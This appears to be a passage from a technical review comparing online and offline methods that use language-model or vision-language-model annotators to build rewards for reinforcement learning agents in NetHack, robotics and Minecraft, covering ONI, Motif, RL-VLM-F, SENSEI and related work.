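Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced the dataset's mean and standard deviation with running values, updated from the agent's experience as it plays. They also replaced the dataset's quantile with a quantile of the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). This quantile is a constant, such as 0 for the 50th percentile or about 1.04 for the 85th. ONI uses 0, so the agent earns an intrinsic reward whenever a score is above the running mean and never gets a negative one. Motif's median threshold allows negative intrinsic rewards.

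NetHack's scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve, since 80 to 90% of screens have no message. If they did, a threshold of 0 would let half of them through, as Motif's median does. Suppose that 85% of the agent's screens have no message and a raw score of 0, 10% have good messages with a score of 2, and 5% have bad messages with a score of −1. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.65.

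| Screen | Share of steps | Raw score | Normalised score | Reward before the episodic count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good message | 10% | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Blank | 85% | 0 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Bad message | 5% | −1 | −1.76 | 0 |

Here only a tenth of the steps earn a reward, which is probably what a designer would want. But if bad messages were common enough to pull the mean below 0, blank screens would be above average and earn a small reward. The episodic count would soon make this reward negligible, because blank screens repeat so often.

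At the beginning of a run, the reward model has few labels. If the training thread updated it continuously from the start, it would go over the same examples repeatedly and could memorise them instead of learning what helpful messages have in common. ONI therefore starts continuous updates only after the annotator has returned 25,000 annotations. Before that, the feedback thread makes a few updates each time new annotations arrive.

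At the average rate for single captions, 25,000 annotations take about 36 minutes, or roughly 60 million of the run's two billion steps. The ranking version takes longer because the annotator reads two captions for each label. The agent trains during this period, so its earliest rewards come from a network that has learned very little. Retrieval has no network to train and can use each label as soon as it arrives.

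### Comparing the three rewards

The table lists the settings from the main experiments, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the intrinsic reward.

| | Retrieval | Classification | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's label | Helpful or unhelpful | Helpful or unhelpful | Which of two is better, or neither |
| Reward for an unlabelled caption | 0 | Predicted label, 0 or 1 | Predicted score, after normalisation and threshold |
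| Generalises to similar captions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives larger rewards for better events | No | No | Yes |
| $\beta$ on the Score task | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $\beta$ on sparse-reward tasks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Main additional settings | None | Network, learning rate, threshold | Network, learning rate, quantile, choice of pairs |

Generalisation matters most when captions vary widely. Each NetHack message about a kill includes the monster's name, so retrieval needs a separate label for every kind of monster. Retrieval still did surprisingly well in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, probably because many of the useful messages in the early game recur. Classification gave a modest but consistent improvement over retrieval. The researchers expect a larger gap in environments with noisier or more varied captions, where the exact text might never appear twice.

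Retrieval is also the most sensitive to annotator errors. ONI labels each caption only once, so one wrong label gives that caption the wrong reward for the rest of the run. In the ranking version, a frequent caption appears in many pairs, so one mistaken comparison affects its score less.

The argument for ranking is that it gives graded rewards. A few coins and a rare artifact can earn different amounts, whereas the other two versions give 1 for both. But ranking did not perform significantly better than classification. The researchers suggest that their tasks take place too early in the game for graded rewards to matter, since the agent sees only a small fraction of NetHack's messages. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on tasks deeper in the dungeon.

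The lookup in the retrieval reward has no settings to tune, so Zheng and colleagues call the reward "hyperparameter-free", but the agent's behaviour still depends on $\beta$ and on the power of the episodic count. Retrieval and classification did better with a large $\beta$ on the sparse-reward tasks and a small one on the Score task, where the intrinsic reward has to be balanced against frequent extrinsic rewards. Ranking was less sensitive to $\beta$, so it may not need more tuning for each new task even though it has more settings.

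### Methods that query a model at every observation

Earlier online methods queried the language model about every observation, so they didn't need a queue or a reward model. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, a 2023 system by Chu and colleagues for robotic manipulation uses a language model at each step to judge whether the observation deserves a high or a low reward. ELLM, which Du and colleagues introduced the same year, uses a language model to suggest goals for the agent. It then turns the goal and the observation into embeddings (lists of numbers) and bases the reward on how close the two are. ELLM also calls a language model for each observation.

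Both approaches are practical when a task needs few steps. At 11 or 12 captions a second, a model could label 100,000 observations in less than two and a half hours. But labelling every observation as fast as ONI's agent plays would take roughly 2,500 copies of the annotator.

Even a smaller model can be too slow. When Zheng and colleagues adapted ELLM to NetHack, they tried replacing the language model with a compact sentence-embedding network, which cut training speed to about a twentieth. They settled on adding up stored word vectors, which is fast but ignores word order.

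Retrieval is similar to Chu's method in that both use a yes-or-no judgement directly as the reward, but ONI also stores each answer for reuse and continues playing while it waits for new ones. Storing answers works in NetHack because the game reuses its messages. If the agent saw camera images instead, two observations would almost never be identical, so stored answers would rarely apply and the system would need a reward model.

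### Late answers and relative rewards in newer systems

Two systems from 2026 handle some of the same problems differently. *Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for training driving agents in a simulator with help from a vision-language model. As in ONI, a separate server answers requests from a queue while the simulation continues. The server groups requests from many simulated cars into small batches and waits only a short time for each batch to fill.

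The platform sends a request at every step, so in this respect it is closer to Chu's method than to ONI. Its default vision-language model has about 1 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it for the task. This model mostly suggests actions, while the rewards come from CLIP, a faster model that measures how well an image matches text.

Qu and colleagues' method differs from ONI mainly in how late answers reach the agent. Each request carries the number of the simulated environment and the step, so the program can attach the answer to the observation that prompted it. The observation sits in a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent can learn from more than once. A flag next to it is 1 if an answer is available and 0 if it is missing or late, and the learning program leaves out the model's advice when the flag is 0. The agent can therefore still learn from an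 answer that arrives late, whereas ONI's first soldier ant stays unrewarded. The flag also distinguishes a missing answer from a negative one, which ONI's retrieval reward does not.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the reward itself in *VLM-AR3L*. A fixed vision-language model compares pairs of images from the agent's replay buffer and picks the image in each pair that shows more progress towards a goal. They use these labels to train two reward models. The first gives an absolute reward by scoring each image on its own, as Motif and ONI's ranking version do with messages. The second gives a relative reward by comparing the agent's current image with one from $k$ steps earlier. This reward is 1 for progress, −1 for lost progress and 0 if the model is unsure.

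To decide between these values, the relative model compares the two images in both orders. Let $p^+$ be its probability that the current image is better, and $p^-$ its probability that the earlier one is better when the order is reversed. The agent gets 1 only if $p^+ > \tau$ and $p^- < 1 - \tau$, where $\tau$ is a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 1, while 0.9 and 0.6 give 0 because the two comparisons favour different images. The agent then trains on a weighted average of the absolute and relative rewards.

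A relative reward can express goals that a single score per image can't. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Fixed scores for each position can't rise with every clockwise step, because the score would have to be higher after a full circle than at the start, which is the same position. Agents learned the task with the relative reward but failed with the absolute one.

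On four Minecraft tasks, agents trained with the combined reward succeeded in 52 to 95% of trials. Agents trained with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses an absolute reward alone, succeeded in 29 to 53%. Each figure comes from only 15 trials with the best saved version of each agent, and the results for RL-VLM-F varied widely between training runs. On six simpler tasks, both methods succeeded every time.

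NetHack's messages may make a relative reward less necessary, because many of them already describe a change. For example, "You kill the soldier ant!" reports a new event, while an image of an empty corridor doesn't show whether the agent has killed anything there.

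## Labelling in batches or in repeated rounds

Motif finishes labelling before the agent starts training, while ONI keeps labelling for as long as the agent trains. Several systems fall between the two. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) stops a simulated robot every few thousand steps to label a batch of its images. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* describes Offline RL-VLM-F, which applies the same labelling method to stored robot data. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) labels images from one agent's exploration and uses the labels to guide a second agent, whose images could then be labelled in another round.

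| System | When the annotator labels | Whose observations | Reward while the agent trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Once, beforehand | An agent trained on the game score | Fixed |
| MaestroMotif | Once, beforehand | A Motif agent and human players | Fixed |
| SENSEI | Once, beforehand | A different agent, exploring without a task | Fixed |
| Offline RL-VLM-F | Once, beforehand | Stored robot data | Fixed |
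| RL-VLM-F | Every 1,000 to 5,000 steps | The agent in training | Changes after each batch |
| ONI | Throughout training | The agent in training | Changes as labels arrive |

### A batch every few thousand steps

In RL-VLM-F, the annotator is a vision-language model that receives camera images and a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The learned reward completely replaces the environment's own reward.

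The run starts with a random policy and a random reward model, and then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts. The program saves each transition (the state, the action, the next state and the reward model's current score) in a replay buffer, and saves the image in a separate image buffer.
2. The program updates the policy on a random sample from the replay buffer.
3. Every $K$ steps, the program draws $M$ random pairs from the image buffer and asks the vision-language model which image in each pair comes closer to the goal.
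4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains the reward model on random samples from the whole collection.
5. The program rescores every transition in the replay buffer with the updated reward model. The agent then continues.

In RL-VLM-F's published algorithm, the agent waits while the annotator labels each batch. ONI needs a separate server, a queue and two threads to avoid that wait. RL-VLM-F can do without them because a batch contains at most 100 pairs.

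Each pair takes two calls to the model. The first produces a description of both images and a judgement of whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second takes that analysis as input and returns 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if the comparison is uncertain or shows no difference. Only the goal description changes from task to task. When Wang and colleagues combined the two steps into one call, the agents did worse on three of the four tasks tested.

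The program discards pairs labelled −1 before training the reward model, whereas Motif keeps them as ties.

The researchers tested seven simulated tasks with the following schedules:

| Task | What the agent must do | Pairs per batch | Steps between batches | Maximum pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Open Drawer | Pull out a drawer | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
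| Soccer | Push a ball into a goal | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a cube into a hole | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Straighten Rope | Pull a rope straight | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Pass Water | Move a glass of water without spilling it | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Fold Cloth | Fold a cloth diagonally | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

These schedules give one labelled pair for every 20 to 100 steps, whereas ONI labels one caption for roughly every 2,500 steps. The higher rate is practical for the robot tasks because they need far fewer steps than NetHack. On Open Drawer, for example, the full budget would cover 500 batches, or 2 million steps. Fold Cloth has the smallest budget because GPT-4V labelled that task, and a usage quota limited the number of calls. Gemini Pro, which labelled the other six tasks, did poorly on images of cloth.

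Labelling during training doesn't guarantee that the labels cover recent behaviour. If the image buffer keeps every image, then by the hundredth batch only 1% of its images were added since the previous batch. A random pair has about a 2% chance of including one of these new images, so a batch of 40 pairs would contain fewer than one such pair on average. New captions in ONI's ranking version are diluted in the same way.

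### Relabelling the replay buffer

RL-VLM-F needs the last step of the loop, relabelling, because it trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from play by older versions of the policy. Soft actor-critic samples the same stored transitions many times, whereas ONI's version of PPO uses each stretch of play once. Each stored transition carries the score the reward model gave it when it was saved, so the scores are out of date once the reward model changes.

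The outdated scores would affect the critic, a network $Q$ that predicts how much reward will follow from an action. For a stored transition $i$, and leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the critic trains towards the target

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q(s'_i, a'),$$

where $r_i$ is the stored reward, $s'_i$ is the next state, $a'$ is an action the current policy would take there, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. An outdated $r_i$ goes straight into this target. Relabelling therefore replaces every stored reward with the updated model's score for the corresponding image $I_i$:

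$$r_i \leftarrow r_\phi(I_i) \quad \text{for every transition } i \text{ in the buffer.}$$

Suppose the untrained reward model gives 0.3 to an image of a closed drawer and −0.1 to an image of a half-open one. These scores are random, but the program saves them, and the critic begins to learn that a closed drawer is better. After training on a few batches of labels, the model gives the closed drawer −0.4 and the half-open one 0.5. The critic would still learn to prefer a closed drawer from samples saved in the first few thousand steps, unless the program relabels them with the new scores, in which case the agent can learn from them that pulling the handle was a good move.

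Relabelling needs no calls to the annotator, but the reward model has to score a lot of images. In a run of 1 million steps with a batch every 4,000 steps and a buffer that keeps everything, it would score about 125 million images. The program also has to store the images, even though the policy uses only the simulator's measurements of positions and angles.

After relabelling, the critic's estimates improve only as it trains on the corrected rewards, so the old reward can still affect them for a while. Wang's group took the relabelling step from PEBBLE, a 2021 method for learning from preferences.

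### Accuracy and results

Wang's group measured the annotator's accuracy by comparing its labels with the environment's reward function. They sorted the image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in progress towards the goal. The labels were more often right than wrong on every task. As the difference in progress grew, the model generally made fewer mistakes and answered −1 less often. The first batches are therefore probably the least reliable, because an untrained agent makes little progress and most of its images look alike.

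RL-VLM-F beat every baseline on all seven tasks, averaged over five training runs. One baseline used the same annotator on the same schedule but had it score each image from 0 to 1 instead of comparing two images. On Open Drawer, the reward model trained on those scores returned zero throughout, probably because the annotator had given most images a zero.

Judging single observations worked much better in NetHack, where ONI's classification version did about as well as its ranking version. This may be because a NetHack message usually reports a complete event, which the annotator can call helpful or unhelpful on its own. A drawer opens gradually, so it is easier to see which of two drawers is further open than to score how open either one is.

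The researchers also replaced the annotator with the environment's hand-written reward function, so every label agreed with that function. RL-VLM-F matched or exceeded this version on every task except Fold Cloth. RL-VLM-F did better on Sweep Into, possibly because the hand-written reward also encourages the robot to grasp the cube, which isn't necessary for sweeping it into a hole.

The researchers made the three robot-arm tasks easier for the annotator by adjusting the camera, making the robot invisible in the images and starting the gripper close to the object. Even so, the learned reward was noisy. Over a recording of an expert completing the task, it dipped slightly many times when it should have risen steadily. On Open Drawer and Soccer it still peaked where the task was closest to completion, and the agents learned despite the noise.

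None of these comparisons isolates the effect of labelling in repeated batches, because none includes a version that collected all its labels before training.

### The same labelling on a fixed dataset

Offline RL-VLM-F keeps the two-stage prompt, the loss and the rule for discarding undecided pairs, but removes the loop. It trains the reward model to convergence and then scores every transition once, since the reward model doesn't change after that. The policy learns through implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates values using only actions in the dataset.

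The researchers tested four of the seven simulated tasks. Each task had one dataset from random actions, one from a partly trained agent and one from a fully trained agent. The table gives success rates for two of the tasks. In the last column, every transition has the same reward, so the reward contains no information about which behaviour is better.

| Task and dataset | True reward | Learned reward | Same reward everywhere |
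|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, random | 99% | 91% | 19% |
| Open Drawer, partly trained | 95% | 85% | 84% |
| Open Drawer, fully trained | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Soccer, random | 30% | 23% | 11% |
| Soccer, partly trained | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| Soccer, fully trained | 42% | 42% | 41% |

The learned reward made a large difference on the random datasets but little or none on the others, because an agent that stays close to good recorded behaviour will do well whatever the reward. A high score on expert data is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good.

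A test in which the researchers generated correct labels from the true reward and then flipped some of them supports this. With expert data for Open Drawer, the agent succeeded 92% of the time even when three quarters of the labels were wrong. With random data, it succeeded 99% of the time with a quarter of the labels wrong, 51% with half wrong and never with three quarters wrong. With data from the partly trained agent, it succeeded only 52% of the time with a quarter wrong, compared with 95% with true rewards, so the researchers' conclusion that the system tolerates 25% errors doesn't hold for every dataset.

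They also tried making simulated mistakes more likely when two states were close together, which is where vision-language models tend to go wrong. Success on Open Drawer fell to about zero with random data and 2% with data from the partly trained agent. With the real annotator's labels, success was 91% and 85%, so its mistakes were evidently less harmful than the simulated ones.

However, the simulated tasks are not a clean test of offline annotation, because the researchers reused Gemini's labels from the earlier RL-VLM-F work instead of having it label images from the new datasets. The images in that earlier work came from an agent as it learned. The results therefore show that a reward learned from one agent's images can score another agent's data well enough for offline reinforcement learning. They do not show whether labels for images from the random dataset alone would have been as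 good.

The researchers did label the fixed dataset itself in a real-world test, where a robot had to pull a sleeve up a person's arm. The dataset came from an earlier study with human participants and contained 485 attempts, some of them failures. GPT-4o compared 4,000 random pairs of images from these attempts. The reward model then learned from point clouds (sets of 3D points from a depth camera) of the same moments instead of the images.

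For safety and consistency, the researchers tested the policy on a manikin and on a second robot's arm instead of a person. They compared it with a policy trained to imitate the recorded actions. Both policies covered about 90% of the manikin's arm. On the robot arm, which is shaped quite differently from a human arm, Offline RL-VLM-F covered 83% on average and the imitation policy 32%. The imitation policy kept pushing forwards when the forearm pointed outwards, and the sleeve got stuck.

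This is good evidence that labelling stored data can work where online training would be slow or dangerous. But imitation and offline reinforcement learning differ in more than the labels, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the annotator. The annotator sometimes missed that the robot was holding the garment and took the person to be already dressed, and it once described a hanger that wasn't there. To avoid pairs that looked nearly identical, the researchers compared only frames at least a set number of steps apart.

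Together, the two papers show that the same prompt and loss work in both settings. They can't show which setting is better, because the papers differ in their reinforcement learning algorithm and training data as well as in timing. A direct test would keep the annotator, the number of labelled pairs and the learning algorithm the same, and change only when the program collects the pairs.

### Collecting the next dataset with a better agent

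Researchers can also update a fixed dataset between training runs. Each round repeats Motif's three phases, and the agent's play becomes the dataset for the next.

*MaestroMotif* comes close to labelling in repeated rounds. Motif's dataset came from an agent trained on the game score, and Klissarov and colleagues then used gameplay from an agent trained with Motif to build the rewards for MaestroMotif's five skills.

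The added human games came from Dungeons and Data, a large public collection of NetHack play. These recordings lack actions and rewards, but the annotator needs only the observations. The human games probably also include events that a Motif agent rarely experiences. Two of the five skills concern shops and altars, but even Motif agents trained to trade averaged only 0.08 transactions, compared with 0.66 for MaestroMotif. A dataset of Motif play alone would probably contain few sales for the annotator to judge.

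MaestroMotif also reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46% of attempts, compared with 9% for a Motif agent trained for that task. For Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives, the figures were 29% and 2%. These gains cannot be attributed to the second round of data, because MaestroMotif also splits the task into skills, uses a program written by a language model to switch between them, and gives the annotator more information about the character. The researchers tested the system without the human games but did not compare the Motif agent's observations with those from the original score-trained agent.

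### Starting from unguided exploration

SENSEI's first agent can learn without a game score, unlike Motif's recorded agent. It uses Plan2Explore, a method that trains several networks to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent for reaching situations where their predictions disagree. Sancaktar and colleagues ran it for 500,000 steps in MiniHack, which builds small tasks from NetHack, and for 1 million steps in Robodesk, where a simulated robot arm can move objects on a desk.

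GPT-4 compared pairs of images from these runs and picked the more interesting one. As in Motif, a reward model learned from these labels, but its inputs were images instead of messages. A second agent then explored with this fixed reward. It also learned a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and trained it to predict the reward too, so the agent can estimate the reward of imagined situations without images of them.

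SENSEI has no messages to count as Motif does, so it combines the learned reward with Plan2Explore's reward for uncertainty:

$$r_t = \alpha\, \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + \lambda\, r^{\text{dis}}_t.$$

Here $\hat r^{\text{sem}}_t$ is the predicted interest of the situation, and $r^{\text{dis}}_t$ is the disagreement between the networks. In the main Robodesk setting, the weights are $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ until the predicted interest reaches the top quarter of recent values. Then $\alpha$ drops to 0.1 and $\lambda$ rises to 1, so the agent first heads for something interesting, such as the drawer, and then tries things whose results it can't yet predict.

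An experiment without the uncertainty term shows why the term is necessary. In one MiniHack task, the agent had to find a key and use it to open a chest. Standing next to the chest with the key earned a high reward at every step, while opening the chest ended the episode, so the agent hovered beside the chest.

With both terms, SENSEI's agent picked up keys and opened doors and chests more often than Plan2Explore. In Robodesk, it interacted more with most objects, while Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm. This comparison somewhat favours SENSEI, because both agents get the same number of steps, but that number leaves out the earlier exploration that supplied SENSEI's images.

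Preparing the images also took some human effort. GPT-4 sometimes rejected pictures of the default MiniHack character with a content warning, possibly because his horned helmet looked demonic, so the researchers replaced him with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. Because the dataset was fixed, they could solve this problem before any agent depended on the labels. For Robodesk, they used hand-written rules to select pairs in which one image was clearly more interesting. GPT-4 then labelled each pair from two camera angles, and the researchers kept only the 139,409 of 200,000 pairs where the two answers agreed. At the prices they report, labelling both views would cost about $1,200.

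SENSEI labels only once, but one of its experiments gives a reason to repeat the process. The researchers replaced GPT-4 with hand-written rules to remove annotator errors from the labels, then compared two initial datasets. When the images came from a Plan2Explore agent, the agent trained on the resulting reward concentrated on the sliding cabinet and an upright block, which the Plan2Explore agent had often knocked while stretching. When they came from an explorer that knew the objects' exact positions and had handled them in more complex ways, the newly trained agent interacted more with the ball, the drawer and a flat block. Some training settings also differed slightly, but the result suggests that a reward learned from one agent's exploration partly reinforces that agent's habits.

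Sancaktar and colleagues therefore propose labelling images from a SENSEI run and training a new reward on them, hoping that each generation will discover more complex behaviour, but they have not tried this. The same reinforcement could also narrow the data, since an agent that spends its time at the cabinet will mostly supply images of the cabinet. The reward for uncertainty should counteract this, though perhaps not completely.

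A further round would also require choosing whether to train a new agent from scratch or continue training the previous one. A new agent would have a fixed reward for the whole run and no old rewards to correct, but it would have to relearn everything the previous agent could do. The previous agent would keep its skills and stored experience, but the program would have to relabel that experience, as RL-VLM-F does after every batch.

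## Which observations get labelled

A fixed dataset contains only the observations its players reached. Online annotation is limited to those the current agent reaches, and the annotator is too slow to label more than a small share of them. For example, neither pipeline has any labels for the Oracle until a player or an agent finds her.

In both pipelines, the reward has to lead the agent to unfamiliar places using labels for familiar events, such as opening doors and going downstairs. Whether this works depends on how much of the game the labelled observations cover and how often each kind appears among them.

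### The circularity objection

Zheng and colleagues argue that offline annotation is often circular. The annotator needs a diverse dataset, but an untrained agent sees little of the game. Researchers therefore have to train an agent to collect the data, and that requires a reward the agent can learn from. They use an annotator because they don't have such a reward.

Motif fits this description. Klissarov and colleagues recorded agents trained on the game score, and used the recordings to build the reward for the sparse-reward tasks as well. Agents trained on the score rush down the dungeon because they earn points for entering new levels and for the gold they find there. The dataset therefore contained many descents, which an agent needs to learn about for the staircase tasks. Agents trained only on the reward for reaching the third or fourth level never succeeded, so recordings of their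 play would have contained far fewer descents. Zheng's group calls the score privileged information, and considers Motif inapplicable when the environment offers no reward that an agent can learn from.

This is a fair criticism of Motif's experiments. It is weaker as an argument against offline annotation in general, because a dataset doesn't have to come from an agent trained on a reward.

People can supply the observations instead. Küttler and colleagues pointed to a public server that had recordings of more than five million human NetHack games, with hundreds more finished each day. *MaestroMotif*'s human games come from *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which also includes games played by AutoAscend, a scripted bot, as *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) notes. Researchers working on NetHack could therefore have avoided the circularity altogether.

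It is less clear how good the resulting reward would be. Motif used no human games, and *MaestroMotif* mixed them with an agent's play, so neither shows what human games can do alone. Human players can also use items in ways that some of the agents' action sets don't allow, so their games might fill the dataset with messages about things the agent can't do. More importantly, few environments have five million recorded games. A new simulator or robot may have none, and the objection is strongest there.

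The agent can also explore without any reward for the task. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents an algorithm that trains policies to reach each state at each time step, then records play by policies drawn at random from the whole collection. In theory, the resulting dataset is good enough to optimise any number of reward functions chosen afterwards, with no further data. But a problem with 1,000 states and 100 steps needs 100,000 separate training runs, and NetHack has far too many states to list.

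*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to preferences. Its algorithm collects exploratory play before asking people to compare it, which is the order offline annotation needs. It explores until the play covers a known set of numerical features. Nobody has such a set for NetHack, so the result shows that the circularity can be avoided in principle but doesn't give a practical way to do so.

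Practical systems use rougher methods. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, has the agent explore with a label-free intrinsic reward before the first preference query. SENSEI collected its images from an agent that explored without a task. Exploration is harder in NetHack, where Klissarov's group tried three methods that reward novelty and none made meaningful progress on the Oracle task. Giving every message a reward of 1, which needs neither an annotator nor a dataset, also failed on that task.

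However, an agent that can't find the Oracle might still collect a useful dataset, because its observations only have to vary enough for the annotator's labels to be informative. Motif includes an experiment that partly answers how much variety that takes.

### Cutting down Motif's dataset

Klissarov and colleagues started with their 500,000 pairs and noted the final game score of the episode that each observation came from. They then filtered the pairs in two ways. To simulate weaker players, they dropped every pair with an observation from an episode that scored above a cap of 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400 points. To reduce variety, they dropped every pair with an observation from the lowest-scoring or highest-scoring episodes, trimming 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% from each end. For each filtered dataset, they trained a new reward model and a new agent, which learned from the intrinsic and extrinsic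 rewards together.

The table gives the results. The researchers report about 100,000 pairs for the 700-point cap and the 25% trim, and a few tens of thousands for the most extreme cuts. The other sizes for trimming are estimates. For example, a 15% trim leaves 70% of the observations, and a pair is kept only if both of its observations are, so about 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the pairs remain.

| Cut | Pairs left | Effect on the agent |
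|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,300 or 1,000 | More than 100,000 | Minimal drop |
| Cap of 700 | About 100,000 | Minimal drop |
| Cap of 400 | A few tens of thousands | Performance collapses |
| 5% from each end | About 405,000 | Minimal drop |
| 15% from each end | About 245,000 | Minimal drop |
| 25% from each end | About 100,000 | Minimal drop |
| 35% from each end | A few tens of thousands | Performance collapses |

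The 700-point cap result is the most relevant to the circularity objection. If about a fifth of the pairs remained, then roughly 45% of the observations came from episodes below 700 points (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.2). Motif therefore did nearly as well without the better-scoring half of its data, so the collecting agent evidently doesn't have to be a strong player.

The collapses are harder to interpret, because each cut made the dataset smaller as well as less varied. Performance might have collapsed because the remaining episodes were too similar, or because a few tens of thousands of pairs were not enough to train the reward model. The two kinds of cut removed very different episodes, yet both caused a collapse at about the same dataset size, which suggests that size was at least part of the problem.

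Two further tests would separate the causes. One is to drop pairs at random until only 45,000 are left, which shrinks the dataset without narrowing it. The other is to draw 500,000 new pairs from episodes below 400 points, using the many observations that Klissarov's group left unlabelled. The second would also be a better test of the objection itself, because low-scoring episodes are probably the closest thing in the dataset to what an agent without a useful reward would produce. If those pairs gave a good reward, offline annotation might need only the data from an exploring agent that is easy to train.

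Even that would not be conclusive, because every episode in the dataset came from agents training on the score. Score is also only a rough measure of coverage, since an agent can descend several levels and die with few points, or earn many points on the first two levels. Counting the different messages that remain after each cut would measure coverage more directly.

### Throwing away ONI's labels

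ONI avoids the circularity by having the annotator label whatever the agent observes, starting from its first step. This works in NetHack because even a poor player soon sees messages that differ in value, such as those for hitting a wall and killing a newt. It would work less well in an environment where an untrained agent sees only equally uninteresting things, because the labels would give it no direction.

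The annotator's 810,000 captions equal about 0.04% of the agent's steps, but their labels cover a larger share because captions repeat. If 85% of screens have no message, a single label for the blank caption covers 1.7 billion of a run's 2 billion steps. The unlabelled captions are among the varied ones on the remaining screens.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much these gaps matter by randomly discarding labels before they reached the store, keeping either a tenth or a hundredth of them. That would leave about 81,000 or 8,100 of the usual 810,000 labels in a run. With a hundredth of the labels, the retrieval version performed much worse, while the classification version did about as well as with all of them.

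With so few labels, retrieval leaves most of the useful things the agent does unrewarded. The classification network can probably learn to recognise other kills from a few hundred labelled ones.

When the researchers ran the annotator on four graphics processors instead of one, it labelled roughly twice as many captions, but performance on the Score and Oracle tasks did not change significantly. They suggest that many of the labels were redundant.

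Random discarding thins out the labels for every kind of message equally, so the 8,100 that remain still include examples of most common events. A fixed dataset may have no examples from the deeper levels, and this test provides little evidence of how well a reward model copes with that kind of gap.

### Why common captions need many labels

ONI's ranking version needs repeated captions in the list from which it draws pairs, even if many labels are redundant. When Zheng and colleagues stored each caption only once, the list stopped growing at about 70,000 captions and the agent failed to learn.

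The researchers' explanation is that the annotator hardly ever saw the captions that matter most for the agent. With 70,000 different captions, the chance that a random pair includes a particular one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{70{,}000}\right)^2 \approx \frac{2}{70{,}000},$$

or about 1 in 35,000. That applies to the blank caption as much as to a message the agent has seen once. If the annotator labelled 400,000 pairs in a run, about 11 of them would include the blank caption. When the list keeps every repeat and 85% of screens are blank, around 98% of pairs include a blank caption. Most of these compare two blanks, which teaches the model little, but about a quarter of all pairs, or 102,000 in the same run, compare a blank with a real message.

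The figure of 70,000 different captions comes from the failed run, and an agent that doesn't learn probably sees less of the game than one that does. In the retrieval and classification versions, the annotator labels each caption only once, so most of the 810,000 captions it labels in a run should be different. That suggests a successful agent sees several times as many different captions as the failed one did. The blank caption would then make up an even smaller share of a list without repeats.

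Zheng's group did not test the explanation separately, but it is plausible because ONI subtracts a running mean from its scores, so one badly estimated caption can remove almost the whole reward. In the earlier normalisation example, where 85% of screens were blank and scored 0, the mean was 0.15 and good messages with a score of 2 earned a reward. If the model has seen too few comparisons with the blank caption and gives it a score of 3, the mean rises to 2.7 and good messages earn nothing. Only blank screens then earn a reward, which the episodic count soon makes negligible.

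The ranking model is also more likely to make such an error because its input includes the game state as well as the message. It has to learn that thousands of different-looking screens are equally uninteresting, and 11 comparisons are probably too few for that.

Classification also stores each caption once, yet it works well. A wrong label for the blank caption would do much less damage with classification, because the reward doesn't depend on a shared mean. The agent would earn 1 for the first blank screen in each episode and very little after that, and the rewards for other captions would stay the same.

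The exact mix of captions doesn't seem to matter much. At most 10% of Motif's pairs have identical captions, so blank captions can make up no more than about a third of its sample (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.1). Blank captions make up most of ONI's list, yet rankings trained on either mix give a useful reward. The failure occurred when the most common caption appeared no more often than any other.

### What theory says about coverage

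Theorists have studied how well a fixed set of comparisons must cover good behaviour. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a dataset of $N$ labelled pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of the states and actions in an episode. They pick a target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, for example a very good player, and ask how far their learned policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of it. If $J$ is a policy's average true reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

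$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different reward functions the model could represent, and $C$ measures coverage. The factor $\kappa$ is large when rewards can differ so much that the better trajectory nearly always wins, because such labels give little information about the size of the difference.

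The guarantee requires the data to cover the target policy, which means that $C$ must be finite. If one kind of trajectory makes up 1% of the target policy's play but only 0.01% of the data, the ratio of the two shares is 100. With a suitable reference policy, $C^2$ is never larger than the highest such ratio, so a ratio of 100 could require 100 times as many pairs for the same guarantee as a ratio of 1. If the target policy does something that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite. $C$ can still be finite if any reward function that fits the labelled trajectories must also be roughly right about the missing ones. A reward model that learns about hidden passages from labels for hidden doors is an informal example.

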